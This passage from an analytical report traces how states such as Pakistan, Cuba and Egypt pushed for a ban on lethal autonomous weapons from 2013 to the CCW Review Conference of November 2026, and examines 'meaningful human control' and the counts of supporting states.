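Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy accepted that autonomous weapons could reduce the attacker's risk, but said the same was true of any other means of warfare. He did not think they would escalate conflicts, because international law obliges states to settle disputes peacefully. He also thought political leaders would be unlikely to delegate the decision to use force.

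Melzer's comparison with other weapons is good. Bombers and long-range missiles also protect the attacker, so that protection alone cannot justify singling out autonomous weapons. The rest of his reply is weaker. Pakistan and the Holy See feared that human leaders would declare war more often, not that a machine would declare it, and leaders have started wars before despite their legal duty to settle disputes peacefully.

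Pakistan had pointed to drones in 2013 as a reason to act early, after years of American strikes on its territory. Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, raised drones again at the General Assembly in October 2014. Aaj News' *Pakistan calls for ban on autonomous weapons* (2014) reports that he called for a ban and also complained that drone strikes violated sovereignty, killed civilians and amounted to extrajudicial killings. He said reports of fully autonomous armed drones had made the issue more urgent.

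The drone strikes are good evidence for banning a weapon early. But they do little to show that human control is what matters, because almost everything Akram complained about had happened while people were controlling the drones.

Poorer states had a further reason to want a ban. Cuba told the General Assembly that month that the weapons would widen the gap between rich and poor countries because only developed nations could afford them, according to the UN's official record. The phrase that Pakistan's delegate had left out of her May 2013 speech referred to developing countries "who may not have access to this technology", as Wareham noted. A government that cannot afford a weapon gives up little by agreeing to ban it. This helps explain why Cuba and Pakistan wanted a prohibition, but it does not make their arguments less sound. The states best placed to build the weapons had an equally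 obvious interest in keeping them legal.

### Why meaningful human control did not settle the matter

Meaningful human control, an idea Article 36 had promoted before the experts' meeting, came closest to being common ground there. Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Britain all stressed its importance. Governments could support the idea without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was, deciding what to do about technology that did not yet exist, or committing to a treaty. Britain promised meaningful human control over all its weapons, although it had opposed a ban the year before.

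Nobody had defined meaningful human control. The ICRC asked whether every situation would require the same level of control, and suggested studying how armies controlled the autonomous functions of existing weapons. Ireland wanted control to be effective, not nominal. Germany acknowledged that the concept might not be a legal principle but thought it could still guide discussion.

The United States preferred the wording of its 2012 directive because it thought "meaningful human control" did not cover everything people do when they design, test and deploy a weapon. Waxman warned that the concept could cast doubt on many systems already in service. India called the concept vague.

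Pakistan objected to the vagueness for a different reason. It wanted "clear and common rules with no uncertainty". If the phrase were adopted instead of a ban, each government could decide for itself what counted as meaningful, just as each could already approve its own weapons under Article 36 of the Protocol. A commander who approved an attack hours beforehand, or a supervisor with two seconds to press a button, might count as in control.

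Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) was more hopeful, suggesting that the concept of meaningful human control could become the basis for prohibiting weapons that do not allow it. In April 2015 Human Rights Watch went further, telling governments that "if you require meaningful human control, you are banning fully autonomous weapons". It counted nearly two-thirds of that day's government statements as supporting such control, and urged those states to call openly for a ban.

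Human Rights Watch's conclusion follows if fully autonomous weapons are defined as weapons without meaningful human control, as Norway described them in 2014, but not if the term covers every weapon that selects and attacks targets without further intervention. Under the wider definition, a state could require meaningful human control and still keep some autonomous weapons. It could say that a ship's crew exercises such control when it switches on an automatic missile defence and watches over it, even though nobody approves each shot.

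## How did the group grow, and what became of its demand?

Ghana was the next state to join the five, in April 2015, eleven months after the experts' meeting of May 2014. By October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted thirty states calling for a ban. Most had joined during CCW meetings in Geneva.

| When | States the Campaign added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 – May 2014 | Pakistan, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Cuba | 5 |
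| April and November 2015 | Ghana, Bolivia, Zimbabwe, Palestine | 9 |
| April 2016 | Algeria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile, Nicaragua | 14 |
| December 2016 | Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala | 19 |
| November 2017 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda | 22 |
| April 2018 | Austria, China, Djibouti, Colombia | 26 |
| November 2018 | El Salvador, Morocco | 28 |
| August and October 2019 | Jordan, Namibia | 30 |

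Nine of the ten states that joined the group in 2016 were Latin American, and the tenth was Algeria. Latin American states eventually made up fifteen of the group's thirty members. Chile and Costa Rica cited the ban on blinding lasers, according to Human Rights Watch, and Argentina asked for a "preemptive prohibition of the development" of the weapons. Algeria's request was nearly as broad as Egypt's had been, covering activities from design and testing to transfer and use.

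Some of the thirty were much more committed than others. Bolivia called for a ban in April 2015 and had not commented on the weapons again by 2020. Brazil attended every CCW meeting on the subject from 2014 to 2019 and hosted its own international symposium in Rio de Janeiro in February 2020.

Few of the states that were building the weapons joined the list. Human Rights Watch named six countries that were investing heavily in them: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Only China was on the list. The other five, together with Australia, France and Turkey, made up the eight states that the Campaign described in March 2020 as firmly opposed to a new treaty.

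### The entries that are hard to count

China called for a ban on 13 April 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added China to the list that day, with a note that its call covered only the use of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign later added to the note that China did not want to ban their development or production. Human Rights Watch found the position unsurprising from one of the countries most advanced in pursuing these weapons. By 2020, China had not explicitly repeated its call.

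Pakistan's first request, in May 2013, was about as limited as China's, but the Campaign put no note beside Pakistan's name. Pakistan asked for more a year later, so it clearly belongs on the list, though the date is less certain.

In April 2018 Austria went beyond its earlier call for a freeze and called for a ban, but only on autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control. This was a narrower class of weapons than Egypt had asked to outlaw. Colombia, which joined the list four days later, had asked for a treaty to retain meaningful human control, according to Human Rights Watch. By then the list included both states that wanted no autonomous weapons and states that might accept some under proper control.

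The Campaign did not count joint statements. That same April, Benin spoke for a group of African states, which recommended negotiating a treaty "at the earliest" and said that weapons outside human control should be banned. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 125 mostly developing countries, had submitted a paper in March asking for a binding instrument with "prohibitions and regulations". Counting every member of the Movement would have more than quadrupled the Campaign's list, but the Campaign instead urged the members to confirm their support individually.

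This was the right decision, because a group can adopt a common position that some of its members hold weakly or not at all. India, a founding member of the Movement, voted in December 2023 against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The Campaign was less careful in its commentary, writing in 2020 that the Movement's members had "continued to call for a ban since 2018". The Movement had instead asked for prohibitions and regulations.

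### From a full ban to a mixed treaty

In 2018 the Non-Aligned Movement proposed a treaty with prohibitions and regulations, which would outlaw some autonomous weapons and set conditions on the rest. Four of the original five states (Pakistan, Ecuador, Egypt and Cuba) were members at the time. A joint paper is weak evidence of what each of them wanted, but it does suggest that they could accept less than a full ban.

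Other supporters made a similar shift. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed negotiations on a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. A state could support such a treaty without wanting to ban every autonomous weapon.

In May 2021, the ICRC made the division more concrete by recommending a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and on those designed to attack people. It would allow others under human supervision, with limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate.

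António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had urged states since 2018 to prohibit weapons that could autonomously attack people. In a message to the CCW in November 2026, he asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

A mixed treaty addresses several of the objections that governments raised in 2014. A navy could keep its automatic missile defences, and Britain's example of a weapon used where there are no civilians could be regulated rather than prohibited. The drawback is that states can all endorse "prohibitions and regulations" even if some want to prohibit almost everything and others almost nothing.

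### What the original five say now

Pakistan still wants a prohibition. Its state news agency, APP, reports in *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems* that the country appealed at the UN to a "handful of states" to stop opposing negotiations. Pakistan wanted those negotiations to produce a binding instrument "aimed at prohibiting" weapons that select and engage targets without human control.

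But Pakistan's vocabulary has changed. In 2014 it rejected "meaningful human control" as too vague to replace a ban. Pakistan (2024) used the phrase itself in a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, warning that AI-enabled weapons raise nuclear risks and make force easier to use, particularly when they operate without such control. (The statement is dated October 2024, but it was written for the Assembly's 80th session, which opened in September 2025.) Pakistan now uses the concept to identify the weapons that worry it most, but this does not mean it would accept human control as a substitute for a ban.

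Egypt's 2014 proposal would have ended even research on autonomous weapons, but in its 2025 submission to the UN, Egypt asked for a ban on only certain systems.

The Holy See, by contrast, has become more explicit than Archbishop Tomasi was in May 2014. In June 2024 Pope Francis told the G7 leaders that they should reconsider developing and using lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use. More recently the Holy See has called for a moratorium. It now clearly favours a ban, at least on use.

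Cuba and Ecuador have both endorsed the mixed approach of prohibitions and regulations. In February 2023, at a conference in Costa Rica, they joined other Latin American and Caribbean states in adopting the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument containing both. Later that year Ecuador and a group of mostly Latin American states gave the CCW a draft sixth protocol that also combined the two.

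Human Rights Watch described Cuba as having promoted a ban "vigorously" since 2014, and Cuba remains active. It spoke at least five times at the CCW's expert talks in March 2026, and Pakistan spoke at least ten times, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### Thirty states in 2019 and ninety-eight in 2026

Halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, the Campaign, now known as Stop Killer Robots, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The number in the headline is more than three times the 2019 total.

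The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that support for a ban tripled in seven years. Each of the thirty states had called for a prohibition, though China's covered only use. The 98 included any state that supported a binding treaty, even one that would regulate most autonomous weapons and prohibit very few. Many of the thirty are probably among the 98, but it is unclear from the total how many of the others want a ban.

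Some of the press did not distinguish an instrument from a ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiations on a "legally binding ban", but the Campaign's own headline mentions an instrument.

Three other totals from the same autumn can also cause confusion:

- Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions for the Campaign, counted 130 states in September 2026 that had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. The 98 may be a smaller group because the Campaign was counting positions at a single conference.
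- It also counted 76 states that were willing to negotiate on the basis of a text the CCW's experts had drafted. Some of these had not said that the result should be binding.
- On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The 163 votes are the weakest evidence of support for a ban. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and a state can vote for one to keep the subject on the agenda without promising to sign anything. The vote shows that very few governments wanted the UN to drop the matter. The committee decides by majority, so no state could veto the resolution.

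### The Review Conference of November 2026

Progress was slow under the CCW's consensus rule. The parties agreed in 2016 to replace the informal meetings with a formal group of governmental experts. In 2019 Russia and the United States were still calling treaty negotiations "premature".

In 2023 the parties told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a treaty or only a political declaration. The group's Dutch chair drafted the elements and revised them from session to session.

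By September 2025 Brazil could speak for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the 76 supporters included 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, which was a majority, but the CCW did not make decisions by vote.

According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair later told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an agency story in Geo News, describes the result as a text defining the weapons, agreed by nearly 130 countries. The United States had cited the lack of a definition in 2014, but this was a much less convincing reason to wait by the time the Review Conference opened on 16 November.

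Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. Four of them had been on the Campaign's list of thirty, but none was among the original five. The European Union wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

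The United States and Russia led the resistance to binding rules. The United States supported further work by consensus towards a nonbinding instrument. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States had proposed spending five years on this work. Maria Zakharova, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, said it was premature to develop restrictions or bans.

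Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia also blocked the conference's opening session over the European Union's right to speak. He said delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the whole week in informal talks.

The parties reached a compromise in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Over 2027 and 2028, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Rauf, giving his personal view, said Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had also objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

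The consensus rule explains this wording better than the balance of opinion does. Most of the parties that spoke wanted a binding agreement, but they needed the consent of states that did not. Each objection therefore removed something from the text until everyone could accept it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding.

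Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

Under the 2023 mandate, the experts were asked for elements of an instrument. They must now produce the instrument itself, which is some progress. Thöni expected them to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could regulate, so the mixed approach may survive even though the mandate does not mention it. But an "instrument" can still be a nonbinding declaration, and any party can block the final text in 2028. Rauf said that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to pursue them outside the CCW if it remained blocked.

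### Could a ban still be preemptive?

Automatic missile defences already existed in 2013, so a ban that covered them would not have been preemptive. Armies have since used more mobile weapons with autonomous functions.

The best-known case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that it could attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone, so its report is good evidence that such a weapon had been deployed but weaker evidence that one had killed autonomously.

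The spread of drones in Ukraine and Sudan is less informative. Deen describes drones in current wars as autonomous weapons, but people still fly many of them and choose their targets. Even so, campaigners no longer describe the danger as wholly in the future. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said after the Review Conference that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield".

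A narrower ban could still be preemptive for weapons that no army has fielded, such as a system that searches for and attacks people over a wide area with no one able to stop it. States would have to define these weapons narrowly enough to exclude those they already use.
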